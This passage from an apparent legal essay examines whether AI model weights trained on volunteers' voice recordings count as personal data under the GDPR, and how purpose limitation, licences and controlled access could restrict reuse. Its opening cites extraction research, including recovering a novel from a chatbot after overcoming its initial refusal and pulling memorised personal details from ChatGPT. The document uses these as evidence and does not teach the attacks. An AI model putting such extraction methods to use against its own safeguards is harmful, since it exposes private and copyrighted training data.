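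Commercial chatbots put filters and trained refusals between the user and the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same novel from four of them. They recovered 76.8% of it from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to overcome any refusal. They eventually recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused at first, but only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The developers have since replaced these models, but the gap between the last two suggests that a developer's safeguards can matter a good deal. These safeguards are part of the product, however, and anyone who downloads weights can run them without the filters.

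The best-known evidence on memorised personal details is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which the EDPB cited in 2024. Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised identifying details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It is hard to call $200 disproportionate effort, which weakens Hamburg's third premise, at least for that version of ChatGPT.

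How often a model reproduces its training data depends heavily on repetition. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a model generates a passage that appears ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. Larger models memorise more, and longer prompts from the original text extract more of it. Repetition also matters for image generators. Carlini and other researchers tested whether Stable Diffusion would reproduce 350,000 of the most repeated pictures in its training data, and found copies of about 100, or roughly one in 3,500.

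These findings put the volunteers in a better position than celebrities. Each made one recording, and their remarks about streets and grandchildren are unlikely to appear widely online. But 10,000 recordings is a small dataset for a model with 100 million weights, and the software will have gone through it many times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the university's model could hold at most 45 megabytes, slightly more than one volunteer's uncompressed 20-minute recording. Divided equally among 10,000 volunteers, this is 4.5 kilobytes each, enough for a seventh of a second of sound or some 700 words of text. The estimate comes from text models and may not carry over to speech. Even so, the size of the file cannot settle whether the weights are personal data,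 because 700 words about a person's life could easily identify them.

### A score estimator and a language model

The information a model could hold is different from the information anybody can get out of it. The university's model returns only an estimated memory score, so nobody can query it for what volunteer 4,071 said about her street. It could well have memorised the 10,000 scores, which would take up a tiny fraction of its capacity, but recovering one would require that volunteer's recording, which the university publishes alongside the score.

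A small classifier can still reveal personal data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that they could recover a recognisable picture of a person's face from a face recognition model, given only their name and access to the model. Each person was a category in that model, so some of its weights were specific to them. A face recogniser trained on MS-Celeb-1M also uses people as categories, but the developer usually discards the part that lists them before putting the model into a product. The dementia model has no category for any one volunteer. The remaining worry is membership inference, a statistical test that can sometimes show whether a particular recording was in the training data, and therefore whether the speaker took part in a dementia study.

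Speech recognition models are closer to what the call-centre company wants to sell, and they are more likely to reveal training data because they output words. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested a model trained on audiobooks. They hid the names in recordings from its training data and had the model transcribe the altered recordings. The model supplied the correct name in 11.8% of cases and some name from the training set in 55.2%. If the university had trained a transcription model on the volunteers' conversations, an authority would have good reason to suspect that the model had retained some of their names, even if nobody had designed it to.

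Whether a model is anonymous thus depends on its task, size and data, which supports the EDPB's refusal to adopt a general rule. A company in branch B therefore cannot tell whether the GDPR applies to what it is downloading merely by knowing that it is a model.

### Are language models personal data?

In 2018, well before chatbots became popular, Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that models might be personal data if attackers can reconstruct training records from them. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) extend the argument to language models in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*.

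Nolte and colleagues argue that some language models are themselves personal data. Language models memorise some of their training data, including facts about people, and output these facts verbatim or in a generalised form. The CJEU interprets personal data broadly, whatever format it is stored in. If an ordinary user can obtain facts about an identifiable person by asking the model, the means are clearly reasonable. Nolte and colleagues conclude that people's rights to access, correct and erase their data extend to the weights. Researchers who upload such a model to a public site would also be disclosing personal data.

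Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, two data protection lawyers, argued in 2024 that regulators should look at the whole AI system and its effects on people, not at whether the model "stores" anything. The GDPR already applies to a system's output, which is how a harmful or false answer about someone reaches the public. This approach works well for a chatbot run by one company, which can filter its answers, but badly for open weights. Anyone can take open weights out of the system that was supposed to control them, and no company is then responsible for the output.

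The same year, David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, argued instead that a model contains personal data only for users who are reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring it out. A bank that uses a model to summarise its own contracts would not be processing personal data from the training set, but a journalist who asks the same model about a politician would be. This view fits *EDPS v SRB* rather well, but it is difficult to apply to a company that distributes a model to customers it does not know, because the company cannot predict what they will ask.

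If a language model gives a date of birth for an obscure person, it may have memorised the date or guessed a plausible one. The answer is personal data either way, since it is a statement about an identifiable person, but it is evidence about what the weights contain only if the model does better than chance. Experiments that compare output with known training text can distinguish memorisation from guessing, which one surprising answer in a chat cannot do.

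Nolte and colleagues' position that some models' weights are personal data is the more convincing one for large language models trained on the open web. The evidence that these models memorise training data is strong, and the EDPB's rule on mixed datasets implies that the weights can count as personal data even if most of them concern nobody in particular. The position would be much harder to defend for the dementia model. It would also make personal data of the weights of a large share of the models that companies now use, including many whose developers could not locate, let alone correct, what the weights contain about a given person. Stalla-Bourdillon, who has examined the court rulings and regulators' decisions on identifiability, describes the law as an attempt to include neither too much nor too little.

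### Song lyrics and stock photographs

Courts have considered the similar question of whether a trained model contains a copy of a work under copyright law. Two judgments issued within a week of each other in November 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models to output the lyrics in largely recognisable form, and the Munich Regional Court thought the texts were too long and complex for this to be coincidence. It held on 11 November that the lyrics were fixed in the models, even though only as probabilities, and that this legally counted as copying. The exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it allows copying for analysis and memorising a whole text goes beyond that. The judgment was open to appeal.

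In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The court still had to decide whether the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. On 4 November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but that these weights were not one, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

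The two courts applied different laws and had different evidence. GEMA could compare lyrics the model produced with the originals. Getty's remaining claim did not depend on the model producing any particular picture. The finding that Stable Diffusion stores no images concerned the photographs in that case, so it is compatible with the discovery of about 100 near-copies of other pictures that were repeated many times in the training data.

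For data protection, the Munich judgment is the more useful comparison. The court answered Hamburg's opening argument about tokens and probabilities, and treated it as irrelevant that nobody could locate a song in the weights. The comparison is limited, however, because a copyright claim requires the model to retain a recognisable part of somebody's expression. A garbled summary of a song would normally not be enough, whereas a garbled summary of a person's medical history is still personal data if it identifies the person. But models are more likely to memorise famous songs than a private person's voice, because the songs appear on thousands of websites and the voice does not.

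### The same weights in different hands

Under *EDPS v SRB*, a set of weights can be personal data for the university and anonymous for the company. In a related example from the EDPB's draft, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. Chatzitheodorou applies this approach to genome sequences in *It's all 'relative'* and points out that a relative's genetic information may identify a patient even if neither the hospital nor the institute holds it. Voices have a milder version of this problem, because family members and colleagues can recognise a speaker without any database.

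If the university kept its recordings secure and gave the call-centre company only the weights, the company would be in roughly Deloitte's position, with a file of numbers but no key linking them to the volunteers. The company would hold anonymous information unless a reasonable effort could extract something about a volunteer from the file.

In branch B, however, the university has published the weights and the recordings on the same website. The EDPB says that when data is meant for independent use by anyone who receives it, the controller should generally assess anonymity from the perspective of those who will have access. Here that means everybody, including people with much more skill than the company. The recordings are additional information that would help an attacker match the weights to a volunteer. Because they are freely available, the company cannot argue that it lacks them.

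If the company is reasonably likely to pass the data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has the means to identify someone, the EDPB treats the data as personal for the company too, even if the company could never identify anyone itself. The same product could therefore fall under the GDPR or outside it, depending on how the company delivers it. Installing software that contains the weights on the computers of 200 call centres passes the weights to third parties, whereas keeping them on the company's own servers and sending customers only transcripts and ratings does not.

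"Cannot be ruled out" is a demanding standard, because a seller can rule out very little about a buyer of its software. It is also in tension with the EDPB's statement that the likelihood of identification need only be insignificant. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have removed this difficulty for companies. According to the National Law Review's quotation, information would not become personal for one holder "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this went further than *EDPS v SRB* allowed. Since the member states want to keep the existing definition, the proposed wording would become law only if the Parliament revived it.

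The GDPR applies to making the weights even if the weights themselves are anonymous for everybody. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* notes that anonymising personal data for a new purpose needs its own legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9 as well. The university trained its model for dementia research, so it has no difficulty here. If it trained a second model on the recordings only to license it to companies, it would be using the volunteers' data for a new purpose, however little of that data the weights retained.

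For the company in branch B, the outcome depends on which model is on the website. The score estimator is probably anonymous, if the university tested it and kept the results, because nobody can extract a sentence or a voice from it and it does not classify speech by volunteer. A transcription model or voice generator trained on the same recordings is probably not anonymous, so a company that downloaded one would be processing the volunteers' personal data even if it had never heard the recordings.

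## Whether the restriction follows the model

In 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB what happens to an AI model that a developer has unlawfully trained on personal data. The EDPB answered with three scenarios, which differ in whether the weights still contain personal data and in who uses the model after training.

The answer covers only training that had no legal basis under Article 6. The EDPB left compatibility out of its opinion, along with the rules on health data, so it did not discuss a company whose only fault is an incompatible purpose. If Helbing is right that no other legal basis can make an incompatible use lawful, the call-centre company's training in branch A had no legal basis and the scenarios apply to it directly. An authority that treated compatibility and legal basis as separate tests could still apply the scenarios by analogy.

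### After unlawful training

In the first scenario, the organisation that trained the model also uses it. Suppose the company in branch A has trained a transcription model on the dementia recordings, the weights have retained some of the volunteers' names, and the company runs the software on its own servers. The EDPB does not regard this use as automatically unlawful and asks authorities to decide case by case. An authority may order the company to erase the data it processed unlawfully, and the company could then not process the same data inside the model. Without such an order, the earlier breach can still weigh against the company if it relies on legitimate interest, for instance because the volunteers could not have expected the use.

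Much depends on whether training the software and running it have separate purposes, which the EDPB also leaves to the authorities. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, treat training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. They write about sales data, such as delivery addresses that a shop later uses to train a recommender system. Finck and Biega also separate training from application for the statistics exception, but add that this is harder with some recommender systems, which need no new data at the application stage. Call transcription is simpler, because the company trains the software on volunteers' speech and runs it on callers' speech. The company needs a legal basis for each stage, and a legal defect in the training does not automatically make the later use unlawful.

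National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions Italy's data protection code, which forbids using data processed in breach of the rules. An Italian authority would therefore have a simpler argument against weights that contain the volunteers' names.

The second scenario covers other organisations that use the model, such as the company's customers. If the company installs its software at 200 call centres, each may become a controller of the names in the weights. The EDPB expects such a controller to have checked that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and it should be more thorough if the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data.

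A call centre would probably ask the company for a written assurance. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems, which may include software that rates employees' calls, to declare in writing that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account but need not treat it as conclusive, because it is the provider's own statement about its product. If an authority had ordered the company to erase data, Article 19 of the GDPR might also oblige the company to tell its customers. The second scenario is therefore largely a commercial risk for the company, because a careful customer would ask where the voices came from.

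In the third scenario, the company trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, so the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The GDPR still applies when the software transcribes callers' speech, but the breach against the volunteers does not make that processing unlawful. The authority can take action over the training and the anonymisation.

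A company that has broken the rule therefore has a good reason to make its model anonymous. This helps the volunteers, and the company would have less reason to remove their details if the breach followed even an anonymous model. But anonymity also lets the company keep the commercial benefit of the recordings unless an authority learns of the training and acts on it.

### After lawful training

All three scenarios begin with unlawful training, but the training in branch B was lawful. The university trained its model for dementia research with the volunteers' explicit consent. A company that checked the model's origin as the EDPB recommends would find a consent form, a stated purpose and no ruling against anyone.

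If the weights are anonymous, as the score estimator's probably are, the company needs neither a legal basis nor a compatible purpose with respect to the volunteers' data. In that case, nobody breaches purpose limitation when the company sells call-centre software built on the model, even though the volunteers agreed to dementia research.

An authority might try to close this gap by treating the release of the weights as further processing by the university. This fails if the weights are anonymous, because publishing them would not be processing personal data. If they are not anonymous, publication has to fit the university's purposes. The consent form mentioned publishing the recordings but not the weights. However, other researchers need the weights to check the study, so the presumption of compatibility for research would probably cover publishing them. The company's plans do not change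 the university's purpose unless the university shared them. If the university had published the weights under an agreement with the company, an authority could argue that its purpose was partly commercial.

The other possibility is to examine the decision to anonymise, which is itself processing of personal data. On that test, the university complies with purpose limitation because it trained the model for dementia research. If its grant application or emails showed that it trained the model to license it to companies, the training would have had an undisclosed commercial purpose. The authority could then act against the university, but the company's use of the anonymous weights would remain outside the GDPR, as in the EDPB's third scenario. If the university thought of licensing only after it had finished training, the new purpose would apply only to the weights, which contain no personal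 data.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, also argue that anonymised data is no longer tied to any purpose, even if anonymising it requires permission. They say that lawyers currently regard anonymisation as compatible in principle with the original purpose, because it leaves little risk for the people in the data.

They consider the gap even wider than branch B suggests, because they treat a third party's purchase of a dataset as a fresh collection. On that reading, the dementia research purpose would not bind a new owner even if the model contained a lot of personal data.

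One argument for leaving the law unchanged is that volunteers lose no privacy if nobody can learn anything about them from the model's weights. They do lose their say in what their contribution is used for, but the GDPR gives them that say only while the data relates to them.

### Purpose limitation for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose purpose limitation for models, which would apply whether or not the weights are personal data. Nobody could train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Training on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would be allowed only if the developer can prove the original purposes of the collection, and if the training and later use of the model follow them.

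Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier vary in how strict they make the link. Their definition for models requires the same purposes, but elsewhere in the paper, and in the dataset rule on their project page, compatible purposes are enough. The stricter version would restrict an anonymous model more than the GDPR restricts personal data. The dialect institute could sell a spelling app made directly from people's posts, since that use is probably compatible, but it could not sell one built on an anonymous model it had trained for research. The looser version avoids this by bringing back the compatibility test, which they criticise because companies apply it to themselves and its criteria are rather arbitrary.

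The developer would state the model's purpose before training and document it for as long as the model exists. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a democratically legitimate institution to decide which purposes are acceptable, because the people a model affects are mostly not the people in its training data and cannot protect themselves by exercising individual rights. They leave the list of permitted purposes to a separate work.

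Anyone who received a model could use, modify or republish it only for its stated purpose. Anyone training on somebody else's dataset would have to trace it back to its original collection, a duty that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call "backward accountability". They want to keep responsibility from weakening as data and models are passed on.

Their scheme for supervision has four steps.

1. The developer checks that the purposes of the training data fit the purpose of the model.
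2. Before training, it assesses what else people could do with the model, including uses it does not intend.
3. If the assessment reveals high-risk uses, the developer registers the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database.
4. If the developer wants to release a registered model openly, it waits for the authority's permission. The authority may require hosted access instead, in which users send queries to the developer's server and never receive the weights.

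The supervisor could be one of the authorities that already enforce the GDPR, the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the European Commission's AI Office could check later uses of high-risk systems against the purposes registered in the AI Act's database.

Under these rules, the call-centre company could not fine-tune the dementia model for its product. The rules would affect the university first. Software that estimates memory from a voice could be useful to an insurer or an employer, so the university would probably have to register the model and wait for permission before putting the weights on its website.

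### Insurance scoring and job screening

In the proposal's main example, an insurer buys the hospital model that predicts psychiatric diagnoses from patients' voices and applies it to callers on its hotline. The GDPR covers this use, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that people who refuse consent may not get insurance, so requiring consent gives callers little protection. The insurer could also build the model into a larger risk-assessment program, where the diagnosis would affect the price but might never be displayed or stored.

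Job screening raises the same problem. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also describe a model that estimates a person's risk of hepatitis B from social media activity. An employer's software could use this model as a component and report only whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Applicants would find it almost impossible to prove that the software used the model, and its developers could easily hide this. According to heise online's *AI models*, an interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, one company already offers employers software that is meant to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

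These harms affect people outside the training data, who never consented. Mühlhoff calls this kind of intrusion a violation of "predictive privacy", because the information is predicted, not leaked. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the law to control the circulation of such models and to apply once someone holds one, rather than only when someone uses it on a particular person. They compare this with environmental law, which restricts dangerous activities before they cause damage.

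They also argue that people may lose trust and stop volunteering for medical research if companies can use the results against patients, even if no patient's own data leaks. They cite the UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurers. This argument also applies to the dementia recordings, though less strongly.

### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

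The AI Act already defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider describes this use in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The description helps determine whether the system is high-risk and what duties apply.

The purpose in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal would begin with the people who gave the data and limit everyone who later received the model. The intended purpose under the AI Act begins with the product, so the university could declare "memory assessment" for its dementia model, and the company could then build a call-rating system on it and declare a different purpose. A provider of a high-risk system must document the original purpose of collecting any personal data used in training, but the AI Act does not require the intended purpose to be compatible with it.

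The 2024 preprint also objects that a provider could describe its system in a way that keeps it out of the high-risk category, or decide that the system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed area. The Act mostly applies when a provider puts a system on the market, so it does not treat the transfer of a model as a risk in itself. The preprint analysed the Act before its final text was available, but these main criticisms still apply.

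The final Act covers some reuse, though. A company that changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. High-risk uses include recruitment, as well as risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. An insurer that used the hospital's model for scoring would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight. If it met them, it could go ahead with the reuse that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to prevent.

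They also criticise the Act's lighter treatment of open-source models, and point out that the French start-up Mistral released its powerful Mixtral 8x7B model openly soon after negotiators announced the exemption in December 2023. The timing is weak evidence that the exemption caused the release, because Mistral had already published the weights of an earlier model that September.

### Objections and replies

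The proposal has had a modest reception. A journal published the main paper in 2025, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier presented it at the Oxford Internet Institute that June. Funta and Kohlenz cite it when they argue that existing legal doctrine does not adequately address companies that reuse trained models for new commercial aims. EU legislators are moving in another direction, since the Digital Omnibus would make training easier to justify and would not bind the resulting models to a purpose. The best-known critics object to purpose limitation for data or AI in general, not to this proposal specifically.

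**General-purpose models.** Many of today's models have no specific purpose to declare. Developers and law firms had made this point to the ICO when discussing purpose limitation for data. One of the firms, Cripps, still thought the principle extremely important but wanted a new way of applying it. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), an American think tank, also asked the ICO to refine its approach. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make a similar but broader point in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, that many regulatory tools rest on assumptions from a time when each AI system had one task.

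Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would apply purpose limitation to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and they accept that this excludes models without a defined purpose. Under their proposal, democratic procedures would produce a list of permitted purposes, users and settings for such models. This is consistent, but a developer could then offer a chatbot like ChatGPT in the EU only for the uses on the list. Legislators would have to predict what millions of people might reasonably want from it, or write entries so broad that they restricted very little.

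*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most training data was collected without AI training as a specified purpose, and that the collections are larger than any single purpose needs. If a model may be used only for purposes that all its training datasets allow, each added dataset can narrow its permitted uses. A model trained on dementia recordings and on street scenes collected for road safety might have no permitted use, although the people recorded for one project would not object to the other. Under the looser rule, which allows compatible purposes, the developer of a general-purpose model would have to test every use for compatibility with every dataset.

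In 2013 the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argued that purpose limitation rests on a misunderstanding of big data, because the data's value lies in patterns that nobody could foresee. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule regulates the finished model and leaves the search for patterns alone. A researcher could declare "basic research" as the purpose and explore freely, but anyone who wanted to use the resulting model in practice would need a new review. This answers Hildebrandt's objection for laboratories, but it means that nearly every useful model would need such a review, since nearly all of them begin as experiments.

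**Open release.** Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that developers could still publish the weights of a model bound to a purpose. Models below the registration threshold could be published freely, and others with permission, as long as every user kept to the stated purpose. They think the rule would make open release more acceptable because it would give the public some protection against abuse. But a model that anyone may download for only one purpose is not open source in the sense software developers usually mean, and its publisher cannot monitor how people use their copies. Hosted access would give the publisher more control but would hinder researchers who need to examine the weights themselves.

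An authority that decides which uses of AI benefit society has considerable power over research and business. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a few large companies already make these decisions, and that a public body would at least be accountable. They also say that when a model affects more people and more important interests, regulation is easier to justify and these decisions need stronger democratic legitimacy.

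They point to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records, as a precedent. Its rules list the purposes for which organisations may reuse health data, including public health monitoring, statistics, teaching and the testing of medical algorithms. The rules also prohibit using the data for advertising, or to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. Legislators can therefore write such lists, but these cover one type of data, for which users need a permit. Writing a list for every powerful model is much harder. Ruschemeier told heise online that the permitted purposes in the Health Data Space are very broad, and that it is unclear how anybody could control the data after anonymisation.

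In the same interview she conceded to critics of the proposal's dataset rule that "there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymized data," because a liberal state has to justify every restriction and nobody can show that anonymous data is harmful in general. She considered models easier to regulate because few organisations have the infrastructure to build them, and she wanted large technology companies to train only on data whose origin they can prove. Her argument supports rules for large developers better than a rule for a university that trains a small model on 10,000 recordings.

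The harm a model does depends on how it is used, not on where its data came from. An insurer could pay people to be recorded, tell them truthfully that it wants to score insurance applicants, and train a model as accurate as the hospital's. It would have used the data only for the stated purpose, but applicants would be no better off than if it had used the hospital's model. The table compares how three approaches would treat the examples.

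| Use | GDPR, if the weights are anonymous | Model tied to the purpose of its data | Ban on health scoring by insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre company uses the university's model | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Insurer uses the hospital's model to score applicants | only the scoring is subject to the GDPR | forbidden | forbidden |
| Insurer uses a model trained on voices it recorded for scoring | only the recording, training and scoring are subject to the GDPR | permitted | forbidden |

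Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier have an answer, because their list of permitted purposes could exclude insurance scoring regardless of what data the insurer used. But then the list protects the applicants, and tying the restriction to the training data gives them no further protection. The tie protects the volunteers' trust, which is a reason to have it for medical research but a weaker reason when people knowingly sold their data. The proposal is easier to defend if the list and the tie are judged separately.

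A ban on uses comes too late, because an insurer can hide a model inside a larger program, but it is also hard to prove that a hidden model came from a hospital. Registration would help with both problems only if developers registered honestly and the insurer got the model from somebody on the register.

### Purpose labels, use bans and a narrower rule

Purpose labels would be a lighter alternative. A label is a statement, preferably machine-readable, that accompanies a dataset and names the purposes it was collected for. Anyone who trained on the data would copy the label into the model's documentation, and a buyer could compare it with the intended use. Mühlhoff told heise online that open data needs licences tied to purposes, which would give such labels legal force. The EDPB lists transparency labels and model cards (short standard descriptions of models) among the measures that may help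 a developer justify its training under legitimate interest.

A label would help most where the law already requires a check. A call centre that had to find out how its supplier trained the software could read "collected for dementia research" and ask questions. But when the weights are anonymous, a label only informs people unless a statute or licence requires them to follow it. Labels also get lost, as the non-commercial restriction did in most of the projects that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

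Banning particular uses is more direct, because an authority does not have to trace where a model came from. The AI Act, for example, prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces, whatever data the developer trained on. But legislators can ban only the uses they think of, and they have no reason to ban better transcription for elderly callers. This approach would not help volunteers who object to that use. Whether the law should help them depends on whether purpose limitation exists only to protect people from harm or also to let them decide what their data is used for.

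For models trained on research data, a narrower rule could fill the gap without a list of purposes for all AI. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mention it in passing. Because research institutions benefit from looser rules on reuse and storage, the models and anonymous datasets they derive from the data would have to stay in research. A developer that had never used the research rules would not be affected. The university could still publish the dementia model, and other researchers could adapt it, but the call-centre company would have to look elsewhere or ask volunteers to consent to a commercial version.

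This rule ties the restriction to the privilege that justified it, which makes it easier to defend than a general duty. But it would also block some uses that most volunteers would welcome. If a company turned the university's model into a dementia test for family doctors, that use would fall outside research even though it served the aim on the consent form. An exception for compatible uses would solve that problem. Legislators would also need to distinguish a model from an ordinary research finding, because the EDPB lets companies exploit research results commercially, and nobody suggests that a published discovery about speech and memory should be off limits to industry.

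## Licences and controlled access

The university in the dementia example runs the website, so it can set conditions on the use of the recordings and the weights before anyone has a copy, without waiting for legislators to write such a rule. The usual way to do this is with a licence, which lets people take the files on stated terms. Controlled access is stricter, because researchers work on the data where it is held and cannot take a copy.

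### Whom a research-only licence binds

If the university adds "for non-commercial research only" to its download page, intellectual property law or contract law could make a company comply. Copyright and the EU's separate right for those who invest in assembling a database bind everyone, including people who get the recordings from a file-sharing site. A contract binds only people who accepted it, for instance by ticking a box before the download.

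The volunteers are not party to the licence. If the call-centre company breaks it, only the university can sue, and it may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the money. Creative Commons licences expressly exclude privacy rights from the permission they grant, so a permissive licence on the recordings would give the company no legal basis under the GDPR. A licence that bans commercial use would help a data protection authority a little, because the ban is evidence of what the volunteers could expect.

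Copyright also leaves a gap, because the EU's general exception for text and data mining covers databases too. After the Hamburg appeal ruling in the LAION case, a university that wants to keep companies from mining its data under this exception should state the ban in a form that software can read.

The terms "commercial" and "research" are both vague. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, asked whether fundamental research is commercial when the researcher works for a company, and whether academic work becomes commercial if the university later patents the result. A firm might also train a model for a charity and then reuse it for a paying customer. The licences reviewed in the paper were unclear on such cases. "Research" is also hard to define because it is often the first step towards a product.

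Many licences extend their conditions to "derivative" works, a term that fits an edited photograph better than a trained model. Benjamin and colleagues thought it highly uncertain whether a model's weights are a derivative of its training data. This matters less in branch A, because training a product on the recordings already breaks the condition, but it is unclear how the finished model may be used.

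In branch B, the company never accepted the licence on the recordings. The university would have to license the weights separately, and it is doubtful whether anyone holds copyright in numbers that a computer calculated. If nobody does, the university can rely only on its contract with whoever downloaded the file, and a second company that gets the weights from the first has not agreed to that contract.

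Benjamin and colleagues proposed the Montreal Data License, which separates permission to train a model from the rights to what results. It would have let the university specify whether a model trained on the recordings could be used in a product. Four years later, most dataset creators were still using licences written for software or creative works.

### How often the conditions survive

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, examined 44 widely used collections of text for fine-tuning language models, which contained 1,858 datasets in total (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). For each dataset, annotators gathered licence information from GitHub, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing datasets and models), the index Papers with Code and the original paper. They accepted a licence only if the creators had attached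 it to the data, not just to the accompanying code. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Annotators searched for the missing licences and found none for 31%. GitHub's label was too permissive for 29% of the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27% and Papers with Code's for 16%. Contributors often assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data.

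The errors matter most for the 432 datasets whose terms the annotators judged to allow only non-commercial or academic use. The audit counted how each site labelled them.

| Site | Marked as restricted | Marked as open to commercial use | No licence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0 | 58 | 374 |
| Hugging Face | 93 | 122 | 217 |
| Papers with Code | 169 | 7 | 256 |

A developer who checked only Hugging Face would have mistaken 122 restricted datasets for unrestricted ones. The 432 datasets include some made with OpenAI's models, whose terms forbid using the output to build competitors. Mahari and colleagues counted that as a non-commercial condition, though they note that it may not bind people who never used OpenAI's service. The audit also provides little information about personal data, since it covers text collections and not medical recordings. It appeared in a journal the following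 year as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024).

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. Licences with few conditions survived to the application in 95.1% of cases, while every type of licence that imposes real obligations survived in fewer than 7%. The creators of wukong100m, a large image dataset, prohibited commercial use, but none of the 89 models trained on it carried the prohibition.

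Most of the loss of licence restrictions happens in training. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same group, found that only 20.7% of non-commercial datasets led to a model with a non-commercial licence. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern for models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

A model that does not carry over its dataset's licence label is not proof of a breach, because developers may license their weights as they like if the weights are not a derivative of the dataset. These studies can also follow only models whose developers name their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts that share at 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether the other developers are more careful about licences or less.

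### The LLaMA leak and use restrictions

A licence can also accompany a model from the start. Meta tried this with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved them one by one for non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but hobbyists were soon running the models on their own laptops.

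Meta's screening of applicants had probably kept out most people with commercial plans, but it could not limit what happened after a recipient, or somebody with access to a recipient's files, passed the model on. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses and prohibited a list of harmful ones.

Licences of this second type, which permit commercial use but ban particular uses, have since become common. Compliance with them has been poor. StarCoder, a model that writes code, had such a licence, but Jewitt and colleagues found that 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the restrictions. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited. Meta could say the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the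 model back.

Developers seem unsure about use bans. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes how Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with them, switched to an open-source licence and then switched back. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached such clauses to its V3 model but not to R1. As of that survey, no court had tested use bans. They probably influence large companies, whose lawyers read licences before engineers start building, and they give a developer grounds to end a business relationship. Neither effect would protect the volunteers from a company willing to break the terms.

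### Working on data without taking it away

Controlled access deals with the copy of the data itself. In a secure processing environment, researchers work remotely on a computer system run by the body responsible for the data. British institutions call this a trusted research environment or a secure data environment.

1. A researcher applies with a plan that names the purpose, the team and the data needed.
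2. If the body approves, it prepares only the data for that project, with codes in place of names.
3. The researcher logs in and works on a remote screen. The system blocks downloads and copying to the researcher's own computer, and records who did what.
4. Anything the researcher wants to take away goes into a holding area.
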